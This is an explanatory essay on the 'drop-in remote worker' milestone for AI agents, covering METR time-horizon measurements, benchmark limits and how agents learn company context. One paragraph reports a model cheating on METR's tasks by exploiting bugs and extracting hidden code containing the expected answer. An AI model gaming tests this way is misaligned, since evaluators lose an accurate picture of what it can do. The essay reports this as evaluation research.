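# The drop-in remote worker as a milestone for AI agents

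## What is a drop-in remote worker?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could take on like a remote employee, without rebuilding its processes around the system. The company would give it accounts, let it learn the business, have it talk to colleagues and assign it whole projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the phrase in a June 2024 essay, and people have since used it to measure progress in AI.

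A drop-in remote worker only has to do remote work, which *Consequences of automating remote work*, a study by the AI research institute Epoch AI, defines as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. This covers about a third of the tasks in US jobs. A system with no body could in principle do all of it, so reaching the milestone does not require robots.

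Suppose an online furniture shop hires a person as a sales analyst. On Monday she gets a laptop and a set of passwords. She already knows how to query a database and draw a chart, but she lacks context, meaning the facts about this company, its projects and its people that general knowledge does not supply. Her onboarding is the process of acquiring this context. In her first week she produces a chart of March sales that counts returned sofas as sold, because nobody told her that returns are recorded in a separate table. A colleague corrects her. By the fourth week she knows that the finance director looks only at figures net of refunds, that one of the two customer databases is out of date, and whom to ask about the warehouse. Her manager now gives her a question, such as why repeat orders are falling, and expects an answer in ten days.

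Now suppose that the shop puts an AI system in the same job. The system is built around a language model, which reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The AI analyst is an agent, which means that the model runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a database query, receives the result and chooses the next action, whereas a plain chatbot would return one answer to each question. The software around the model, called its scaffold, runs the queries, keeps notes in files and sets the procedure for the work.

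On its first morning, this agent can read more company documents than the human hire will read all month. But its context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, and a company's messages, contracts and code can run to many times that. The agent will also miscount the returned sofas, for the same reason the person did. After being corrected, the person still remembers the correction in week four, but the agent starts its next task without it unless the scaffold stores it and brings it back at the right moment.

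An agent has an advantage over a human hire because it can be copied. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a digest of Aschenbrenner's argument, makes this point about AI researchers, which a developer can replicate after onboarding. If the shop's agent does learn the business, the shop can run ten copies of it the next day, whereas a second human analyst would need a month to learn it herself.

### Aschenbrenner's description

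Aschenbrenner introduced the phrase "drop-in remote worker" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his series *Situational Awareness*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work. The best-known model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly answered questions in short exchanges. Aschenbrenner pictured an agent that "joins your company, is onboarded like a new human hire", messages colleagues on Slack, uses the company's software and submits code for review. It would also complete big projects that would take a person weeks of independent work. He expected something like this by 2027.

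Aschenbrenner thought drop-in remote workers would require somewhat better models than GPT-4, and possibly not much better ones. He expected much of the gain to come from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. In his simplest example, mathematics, a person usually fails at a hard problem if they must answer with the first thing that comes to mind, yet for some years users had language models answer that way. The same model did far better when users had it write out its steps, a technique known as chain of thought. Aschenbrenner estimated that for mathematics and reasoning problems, this was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in effective computing power.

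He had measurements on his side. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The raw model succeeded on 5% of them, the version that OpenAI released on 20%, and a version with further training, tools and a better scaffold on nearly 40%. On SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, he gave GPT-4 about 2% by itself and 14% to 23% inside the scaffold of Devin, an early coding agent. So a good deal of usable ability did lie outside the base model. (He added that he did not know how well Devin worked in practice.)

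Three ingredients were still missing, on his account, and the furniture shop's analyst needs all of them.

Aschenbrenner put onboarding first on his list. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents, seen its Slack history or spoken to the team. Such a person is of little use on the first morning but quite useful after a month. He suggested that a very long context window might solve this, and pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in over a million tokens, had learned a rare language from a dictionary and a grammar placed in its window. That result is impressive, but a grammar book is a written, orderly account of its subject, and some of what a new hire has to learn, such as the furniture shop's rule about returned sofas, was never written down.

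He also wanted models to think for longer while they work, which means using more test-time compute, the computation a model spends on a task after its training. Aschenbrenner treated each token as a word of inner monologue and assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens and a three-month project to about three million. He estimated that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently, equivalent to a few minutes of thinking. Reaching millions would be a ten-thousandfold increase.

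He guessed at the value of such a factor using a result from the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computation during play made up for 10 times less computation in training. If the same exchange rate held for language models, ten thousand times more thinking would be worth roughly a thousand times more training, which he likened to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The estimate depends heavily on whether the Hex result carries over. Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, so extra search reliably improves play, but three months of work doesn't help an analyst who is answering the wrong question.

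The remaining capability was computer use, the operation of ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. He compared ChatGPT in 2024 to a human in an isolated box whom you could text. A remote worker has to join video calls, send email, read shared documents and use whatever programs the company uses. He thought this was perhaps the most straightforward of the three to add.

The term "unhobbling" implies that a model already has an ability that only needs to be released. The METR figures make that believable for step-by-step reasoning. It is much less obvious for a month's worth of learning about one company, because a model cannot have latent knowledge of facts it has never encountered, and it may or may not have a latent skill at learning them. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that unhobbling might not go as far as he hoped, leaving us "stuck with merely expert chatbots, rather than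 expert coworkers".

### Older versions of the idea

The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can hold is much older than the phrase "drop-in remote worker". In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks his test as more demanding than tests in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earns a university degree.

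Nilsson's employment test covers more jobs than a drop-in remote worker could do. The job list on his lecture slides includes financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. A perfect drop-in remote worker would score well on the first two but zero on the last two, because they require physical work.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, came much closer with her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", one whose many copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. To estimate how large that model would need to be, she imagined a system capable enough to have this effect, which she called a "virtual professional".

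In the draft, the virtual professional had to work faster than a person at no greater cost. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, she instead described a "virtual human" that could do the range of things a human worker does remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She did not expect anyone to build exactly that. She called it "sufficient if not quite necessary" and said that a model with some gaps, but strong where people are weak, could have the same effect.

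By 2020, descriptions of the idea already included remote work and a comparison with a worker's cost. In these descriptions, neither Nilsson nor Cotra asked how the machine would get to know a particular employer. Cotra used her virtual worker to estimate a quantity of computation. Aschenbrenner turned it into a product that has to be useful within a month of arriving, which made onboarding part of the test.

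### Four claims under one name

Aschenbrenner used the phrase loosely himself. In one passage the drop-in worker is a single agent that joins a single company. In another it automates "all the jobs that could be done remotely". When he explained what he meant by AGI, he spoke of a system that could fully do his own job or his friends' jobs. Other writers have inherited the ambiguity, and at least four different claims now go by the same name:

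- One AI system can fill one remote job.
- One AI system can fill most remote jobs.
- AI systems, taken together, could do 99% of today's remote jobs.
- Companies have in fact automated those jobs.

Suppose everything went well at the furniture shop. The human analyst left a year ago, the shop did not replace her, and the agent now does all of her work to her manager's satisfaction. The shop then tries the same agent as a recruiter and as a buyer who negotiates with suppliers. It misjudges candidates and gives up discounts, so the shop goes back to people for both jobs. The agent fills one remote job, but it cannot fill most of them, however good an analyst it is.

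Its success also leaves open whether AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Open Philanthropy, in an analysis of how suddenly AI might take over mental work, points out that "AI could readily automate" some share of tasks only if it is capable enough and there is enough computing power to replace every human who does them. If the available chips can run 50,000 copies of the analyst and the world employs two million people in such jobs, AI could not yet automate even sales analysis. The last claim fails because most other shops still employ their analysts.

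Thousands of specialised programs could also cover 99% of remote jobs between them without any one of them being able to fill most jobs. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) accepted either a single broadly capable system or a collection of narrow ones as transformative AI, provided it replaced humans for at least half of economically useful work. Jobs that AI can automate may not disappear, either. *What Will Remain for People to Do?* considers a world in which machines perform every economically useful task more productively than people, and argues that some paid work would remain for humans even then.

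Much apparent disagreement about the milestone comes from mixing up different definitions of it. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the answer to a question about the drop-in remote worker was that it depends on whether the term means literally everything people can do remotely or only most things. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once set a safety threshold based on a single job, at AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only" researcher, as quoted in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*. Cotra has since moved to a much higher bar, describing to Robert Wiblin a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" that would beat the best humans at any remote computer task.

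Even the one-job claim is hard to check. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher picked three tasks that he and his colleagues had done, chosen to require long planning, creativity and taste. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI to do it unaided, and asked whether the result was good enough for him to use, which is roughly an employer's standard. But a job involves more than three sample tasks, and much of it is working out which task needs doing.

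### Is "employee" the right picture?

Some critics object to modeling AI agents on remote workers. They argue that a job has one set of duties, an eight-hour day and somebody to ask because the company expects a person to fill it. The furniture shop needs to know which products are running out and why customers stop coming back. So far it has met that need by hiring an analyst, but a program that watches every order as it arrives and warns the buyer directly might meet it better, and it wouldn't need onboarding or a Slack account. On this view, a company that waits for a drop-in worker overlooks help it could already have had.

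The best-known alternative is Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", in which separate AI systems, each with its own task, do the work that others expect from one general agent. Critics who favour it also worry about safety, because they expect a developer who sets out to build an employee to give the system more independence than most of the work requires.

José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher writing for the OECD, distinguishes between handing a task over to a machine entirely, which he calls externalisation, and using an "AI extender" that works closely with the person. An extender such as a phone's navigation app shows the position and the best route, while its user still walks through the city and decides where to go. Hernández-Orallo holds that machines in general complement or extend people rather than replace them. The drop-in worker is the purest form of externalisation,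 so if he is right, it is odd to treat it as the natural goal. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* describes two narratives that have competed since the beginning of AI, and argues that the choice between them, once academic, now has practical consequences for anyone who must decide how to work.

Defenders of the image argue that it fits how offices already run. Dror Poleg, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Working Remotely*, observes that since the COVID-19 lockdowns most white-collar work has taken place in Slack conversations, video meetings, shared spreadsheets and code repositories, even when everyone sits in the same building. An AI that can use those tools needs no special setup, which is why Aschenbrenner expected it to be far easier to integrate than earlier models. Colleagues may also work better with an AI that behaves like one consistent person. *Estimating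 the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that "virtual employees" who join teams as drop-in replacements may benefit from a stable professional personality that others can rely on.

Another reply seems better, which is that somebody has to specify what a service should do. A manager who asks an analyst why repeat orders are falling does not know what data will answer the question, or whether it is the right question, and she delegates it so that she doesn't have to find out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had this sort of delegation in mind in a 2024 essay, excerpted on the website Brothers Judd, when he described AI that takes on tasks of hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". Neither the navigation app nor a program that watches stock levels can do that.

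The critics are probably right that much automation will not look like hiring, and the defenders are right that some work is hard to divide into services in advance. This matters more for claims that one system can fill one job, or most jobs, which are about something like an employee, than for claims that AI could do or has done 99% of remote work, which are only about the work. If the furniture shop replaced its analyst with a dozen small programs, none with a name or a login, it would have automated her job without taking on a drop-in remote worker.

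## Why is a long task horizon not enough?

Many predictions that drop-in remote workers will arrive soon rest on one measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the best models' horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR had measured something much narrower than the ability to replace an employee, but many readers extrapolated the trend and reasoned that a model with a one-month horizon could work for a month without help and could therefore do an employee's job. Second Thoughts complained at the time, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, that people took the study as confirmation that AI would be able to replace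 most remote workers within five years.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longest, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, is to write code that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without counting any twice. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts needed 23 hours 37 minutes on average.

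METR gets most of these times by paying people to do the tasks as fast as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI agent, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

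An agent then attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating and rescore them where necessary.

The last step turns the passes and fails into one number. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to predict success from the logarithm of how long the task takes a human. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. The predicted success rate starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which it reaches 50%.

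Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 16 hours. Nor does it mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every 16-hour task. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time, GPT-5 had succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for an employer than a 50% chance on every task, because a manager can learn which jobs not to give the agent.

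### The latest values

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. By February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Growth had also sped up. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the model's time horizon, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

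METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

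The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's revisions can have effects of similar size. When METR changed its task suite and testing software in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, though the model was the same.

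Cheating can also make a model's task horizon hard to measure. When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the estimate depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model exploited a bug or broke the rules of the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold.

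### What a horizon implies about reliability

Few managers would hand over work that fails half the time, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. Because two points determine a logistic curve, one can use these figures to estimate how short a task would have to be for the model to succeed 99% of the time.

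Let p be the probability of success, t the length of the task in human time, and H the 50% horizon. METR's kind of curve can then be written as

p / (1 − p) = (H / t)^b

The left side is the odds of success, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4. With H at 960 minutes and the 80% horizon at 186 minutes,

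4 = (960 / 186)^b, so b = ln 4 / ln 5.16 = 1.386 / 1.641 ≈ 0.845

A 99% chance means odds of 99, so

99 = (960 / t)^0.845, which gives t = 960 / 99^(1/0.845) ≈ 960 / 230 ≈ 4 minutes

On this curve, a model with a 50% chance of completing two days of a programmer's work is 90% reliable on 71-minute tasks, 95% reliable on 29-minute tasks, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes.

The four-minute estimate is extrapolated far beyond the two points, one of which is only a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the estimate would fall to about 50 seconds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the model's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would raise the estimate to nearly 10 minutes.

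The shape of the curve is also in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The four-minute figure is within that range, so a model that fails one in twenty half-hour tasks might fail four-minute tasks almost as often.

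METR does not publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and partly because a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If the grading program wrongly rejects one correct answer in a hundred, even a perfect agent scores only 99%.

Even so, the tasks an agent can do dependably are far shorter than its headline horizon. How much that matters depends on the job. Suppose the furniture shop's agent does ten half-hour tasks a day at 95% reliability. If its failures are independent, it gets through about 60% of days without one. That may be fine for charts that the analyst's manager will check anyway, but it is alarming if the tasks include emailing prices to customers. People make mistakes too, and METR's human testers failed some of their attempts.

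A low starting point also doesn't have to mean a long wait. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. Getting from four minutes to an eight-hour day would take about seven doublings, or roughly two years at the latest reported rate. This estimate depends on the uncertain four-minute figure and assumes that the trend holds.

### What the tasks leave out

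METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified. This keeps the comparison between agents and people fair and lets a program grade the work, but it also leaves out much of the furniture shop analyst's weekly work.

METR's tasks leave out a company's history. Everyone who attempts one starts with little or no background, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project may be much faster, up to ten times by an estimate that Naam cites. An agent that can do eight hours of a newcomer's work might therefore be doing what a second-year analyst at the company does in under an hour.

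METR's tasks also don't involve colleagues. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. One difference is that none of METR's tasks involve interacting with other autonomous agents. The analyst, however, has to get the warehouse manager to explain a strange number, and the manager may be busy or unwilling.

Her instructions also change. The finance director asks for sales by region, then decides after seeing them that he wanted profit by region. The 3,000-word description of the payment-matching task doesn't change during the task. The analyst also has several duties at once, so when a supplier's price file arrives broken on the day a report is due, she must decide which can wait. In METR's tests the agent gets only one task, so it doesn't have to make that kind of decision.

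Two more differences on METR's list are that few of its tasks require careful use of a limited resource and very few punish a single mistake. An agent that writes faulty code can usually run it, see the error and try again, but it can't take back a discount code it has emailed to 50,000 people.

Finally, a program has to be able to check whether the work succeeded. It can check whether two payments match, but not whether a report answered the question the director had in mind or whether a client will like a logo.

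In its original study, METR rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how closely they resembled untidy real work, and agents did worse on the messier ones. In later work it compared algorithmic grading, which checks whether the output passes a set of automatic tests, with holistic grading, which judges whether the work as a whole is good. Agents scored substantially lower under holistic grading. The two grades can differ a great deal even for code, since a program may give the right answers and still be too tangled for any colleague to agree to maintain it.

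These findings show that agents perform worse on messy work, but they do not show that progress on it stops. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement of the 2025 study, describes checks on subsets of tasks filtered by messiness and concludes that the results were not especially sensitive to the choice of tasks.

The November 2026 update also included work that depends on judgment. METR had models design new tests for AI systems and asked its own researchers to score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR employees considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are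 somewhat at odds, but both indicate that the models did much worse on these tasks than on checkable work.

OpenAI's records of its own research give a more direct comparison. *Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, reports that agents working alone completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate therefore falls below half at a few hours, while on METR's suite the best models have a time horizon of about a working week. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for requests that were ambiguous or impossible.

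### When longer work is no harder for an AI

The problem so far has been that horizons are shorter outside METR's tests, and much shorter in some kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons for computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. At that ratio, a 16-hour horizon in programming would correspond to one of 10 to 24 minutes in computer use. The ratio has probably changed since 2025, but METR expects horizons to still vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

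A task horizon of any length presupposes that longer tasks are harder, which does not hold for remote work in general. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a benchmark of 240 paid freelance projects on which human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped these projects by how long they had taken the professionals and calculated each model's success rate in each group. The success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased.

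The best model succeeded on 15.8% of projects overall. If its success rate is about the same for short and long projects, it doesn't cross 50% at any length, so there is no horizon to report.

The time a person needs for a task measures human effort, but a quite different part of the task may be difficult for an AI. Current models cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly after years of ear training. They also fail at playtesting games that run in real time. Yet they can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours. An illustrator spends most of that time drawing and redrawing, which an image generator does not have to do.

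The result has limits. A success rate of 15.8% on 240 projects is about 38 successes, and dividing those among several groups leaves so few in each that a slight effect of length could easily go undetected. The groups may also contain different kinds of work. If the long projects include more illustration and the short ones more audio, success could fall with length within each kind while the overall rate stayed flat. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in specific fields such as coding. OpenAI also found that doubling the length of a research task lowered its agents' success rate by 11 percentage points. The kind of work made a much bigger difference there too, with a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, although some of that gap may also reflect length.

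Scores on the RLI also depend on who does the grading. One architecture project called for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, misshapen 3D model. A client who opened the 3D model would see the problem immediately. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge to do such checks, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed about 6%.

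### From a month-long task to an employee

If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow from a working week to a working month in two doublings, or a little over seven months. Concluding that an agent could then do an employee's job requires assuming that a system able to do a month-long task can also do the shorter tasks that make up the job. This is roughly true within software, but the RLI result suggests that it is false for remote work as a whole.

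Suppose the furniture shop's agent rebuilds the sales forecast from scratch, which would have taken the analyst a month. The next day it joins a ten-minute call with a supplier and fails to notice that he is stalling. The shop could not have predicted that failure from the agent's month-long horizon. The shop also can't hire a person for just ten minutes a day, because whoever takes the call must know enough about the orders to understand what the supplier is avoiding. A few short tasks like this, scattered through the week, could keep a human in the job long after the agent can do the tasks that take up most of its hours.

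METR's benchmark does tell us something about the replacement of human workers, though Witkin concludes that it reveals almost nothing. To complete a long task in METR's sense, an agent has to plan, notice when the plan has failed and recover. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. METR's typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and use of tools. Any remote worker needs those abilities. An agent that loses track of its work after ten minutes could not do the analyst's job, even if it knew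 the company well.

There is also some evidence that the same improvements carry over to messier work. Between March and October 2026, success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46%. The best RLI score has also risen quickly, partly because of better scaffolds. Horizons could well be a useful guide to which models are better at remote work but a poor guide to which tasks a given model can do. An employer choosing between two agents could sensibly prefer the one with the longer horizon, but would have to try it on the analyst's actual work to decide whether to leave her post unfilled.

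Naam is less impressed by the carry-over. He argues that the gap between the tests and real work is widening, because the task length at which OpenAI's agents reach 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. His data cover only a few months, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figures. But there is also evidence of a current gap that does not depend on his adjustments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

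## How does an agent learn about the company it works for?

Agents have trouble in a real office partly because they don't know the company. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, describes the first day of a new job, when every small task takes research and you have to ask someone whom to ask. According to the essay, current models do everything "in their first hour on the job". Aschenbrenner called this the onboarding problem and thought that a very long context window might solve it. Whether that would work depends on how much a newcomer's ignorance hinders the work and where the missing facts are.

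### What being new costs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a small experiment on how much longer work takes people who are new to a codebase. METR took five recent issues (requests for a repair or a change) from one of its own code repositories. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed for each and had outside contractors attempt the same issues. METR split one issue into two tasks, and it has times from both groups for four tasks.

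| Work | Maintainer | Contractor | Slowdown | Extra time | Contractor's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charting step that crashes | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2× | 76 min | Usable as it was |
| Missing reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7× | 93 min | Needed changes first |
| Half of the split issue (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8× | 64 min | Usable as it was |
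| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6× | 88 min | Usable, with quibbles |

METR sums this up as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times. The recorded minutes support that range, but four short jobs are very little evidence, and the lowest ratio is probably too low because that contractor didn't finish the fix.

On every job the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer, a much narrower range than that of the ratios. The contractor seems to need an hour or so to set up the software and work out how the code is organised, whatever the size of the job. If so, the delay is a smaller share of the total time on longer jobs. A task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about six and a half, whereas with a tenfold slowdown it would take the maintainer less than one. METR has no contractor time for the one long issue in the set, which took a maintainer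 almost four hours, so this can't be tested with its data.

METR also ran three models from 2024 on these issues, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The models failed to add comments to ten files in all of roughly 30 attempts, even though the job takes a maintainer only five minutes. It takes a contractor an hour and a half, and METR would have expected those models to struggle with a task of that length. This fits METR's advice to interpret a time horizon in terms of how long tasks take a newcomer. An employer who wants to know how much of an experienced analyst's week an agent could do has to convert a newcomer's hours into an experienced worker's, and nobody has measured that ratio well.

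Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools. One had to ask what DVC was (it is a program for managing data). The models didn't have this problem, but they had trouble navigating the wider codebase.

METR extrapolated to a one-month time horizon partly because new hires begin to be useful after about a month. It suggested that an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up context as an employee does. But METR's tasks need little context, so an agent could complete month-long tasks of that kind and still be poor at learning how a particular company works.

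### Where the missing facts are

*Harder Than the Task* (2026) classifies what makes workplace tasks difficult. It sorts the knowledge a task needs by whether it is in one place or spread among people and systems, whether the sources agree, and whether anyone can put it into words. In the furniture shop, this gives roughly three kinds of context.

Some of what an agent needs to know about the company is written down where the agent can find it, such as a refund policy in a shared folder. Under the scheme, even a huge number of documents count as easy in this respect, provided the agent can open them all without help.

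Some of what an agent needs to know about a company is written down, but it is scattered or contradictory. A shop might have two customer databases, one of them out of date, and an email listing a supplier's prices that a later email corrects.

The rest is in people's heads. This includes the rule about returned sofas, which anyone in the warehouse could state in a sentence if asked. It also includes the buyer's sense of which suppliers are bluffing, which she couldn't write down if she tried. The scheme uses "tacit" only for knowledge like hers, which a newcomer has to infer from examples or practice.

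### Reading and searching

The simplest way to give an agent written context is to load the documents into its context window. This works well for a handful of files. But the model has to process all the text again for each new task, unless the provider stores part of the computation. In the standard design, the model also compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

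Most companies have far too much text to fit in a model's context window. To test search systems, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) generated about 500,000 documents from an invented software company for *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. Slack and email account for nearly 80% of them, while the tidy wiki pages that a manager might think of as "the documentation" account for 1%. If the average document had only 200 words, the collection would fill a million-token window more than 130 times.

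Agents mostly learn about a company by searching its documents. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, a program cuts the documents into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. It turns the question into a list too, then puts the pieces with the closest lists into the model's context window. Connectors let the agent search Slack, email or the sales database as well. Searching takes much less computation than reading everything, but the agent sees only what the search returns, and a search for "repeat orders" may miss a report that uses a project codename instead.

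Company records are hard to search because so many of them resemble each other. Sun and colleagues measured how close in meaning a typical document is to its ten nearest neighbours, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Real documents from Onyx, the company behind the benchmark, scored 0.83, and a collection of web pages scored 0.69. The right document therefore tends to have near-copies, including old versions with different figures.

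Newer systems let an agent search again if its first search doesn't find what it needs. *AgenticRAG* (2026) gives the agent one tool to search the whole collection, another to look for a phrase inside a document and a third to open the document. The agent can read the refund policy, notice that it refers to a definition of net sales, and search for that definition. Coding agents explore a codebase in much the same way, listing folders, searching for a function's name and opening the files that use it. This takes more steps and more time than a single search.

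A company can also use software to extract requirements from its documents before an agent needs them. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) describes a store built this way from one organisation's documents. Only 0.5% of the claims in the store lacked support in the documents, but it held just 80% of the requirements. An agent that relies on such a store will rarely follow an invented rule. However, it will lack one real rule in five, with no warning that any are missing.

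### Handing over the files or leaving the agent to find them

The clearest measurement of how much having to search for files hinders an agent comes from *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026), which rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from records donated by a real one. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on things that had happened there, such as an audit of a supplier's change. For each task, each expert also selected the files a worker would need, typically nine. Three models then did every task under two conditions. In one they got an expert's selection, and in the other they got everything the employee in that job could see, which for several jobs was 775 files.

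Hua and Lian scored the agents' work on 72 criteria for whether it was ready for sign-off. The agents met 76.7% of the criteria when they were given the files and 68.0% when they had to search for them. The 8.7-point gap has a wide 95% interval, from 1.0 to 15.6. The agents read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of criteria when given the files and 72.8% when searching. Where they had read the evidence, they met about the same share of criteria in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%), so missed documents account for essentially the whole gap.

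Having to search for files lowered agents' scores less than the onboarding problem might suggest. Agents that had to search failed 32% of the criteria, and agents given files selected by experts still failed 23%, so most of the failures would remain if search were perfect. On one task, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, possibly because the experts had left out related records that explained the evidence.

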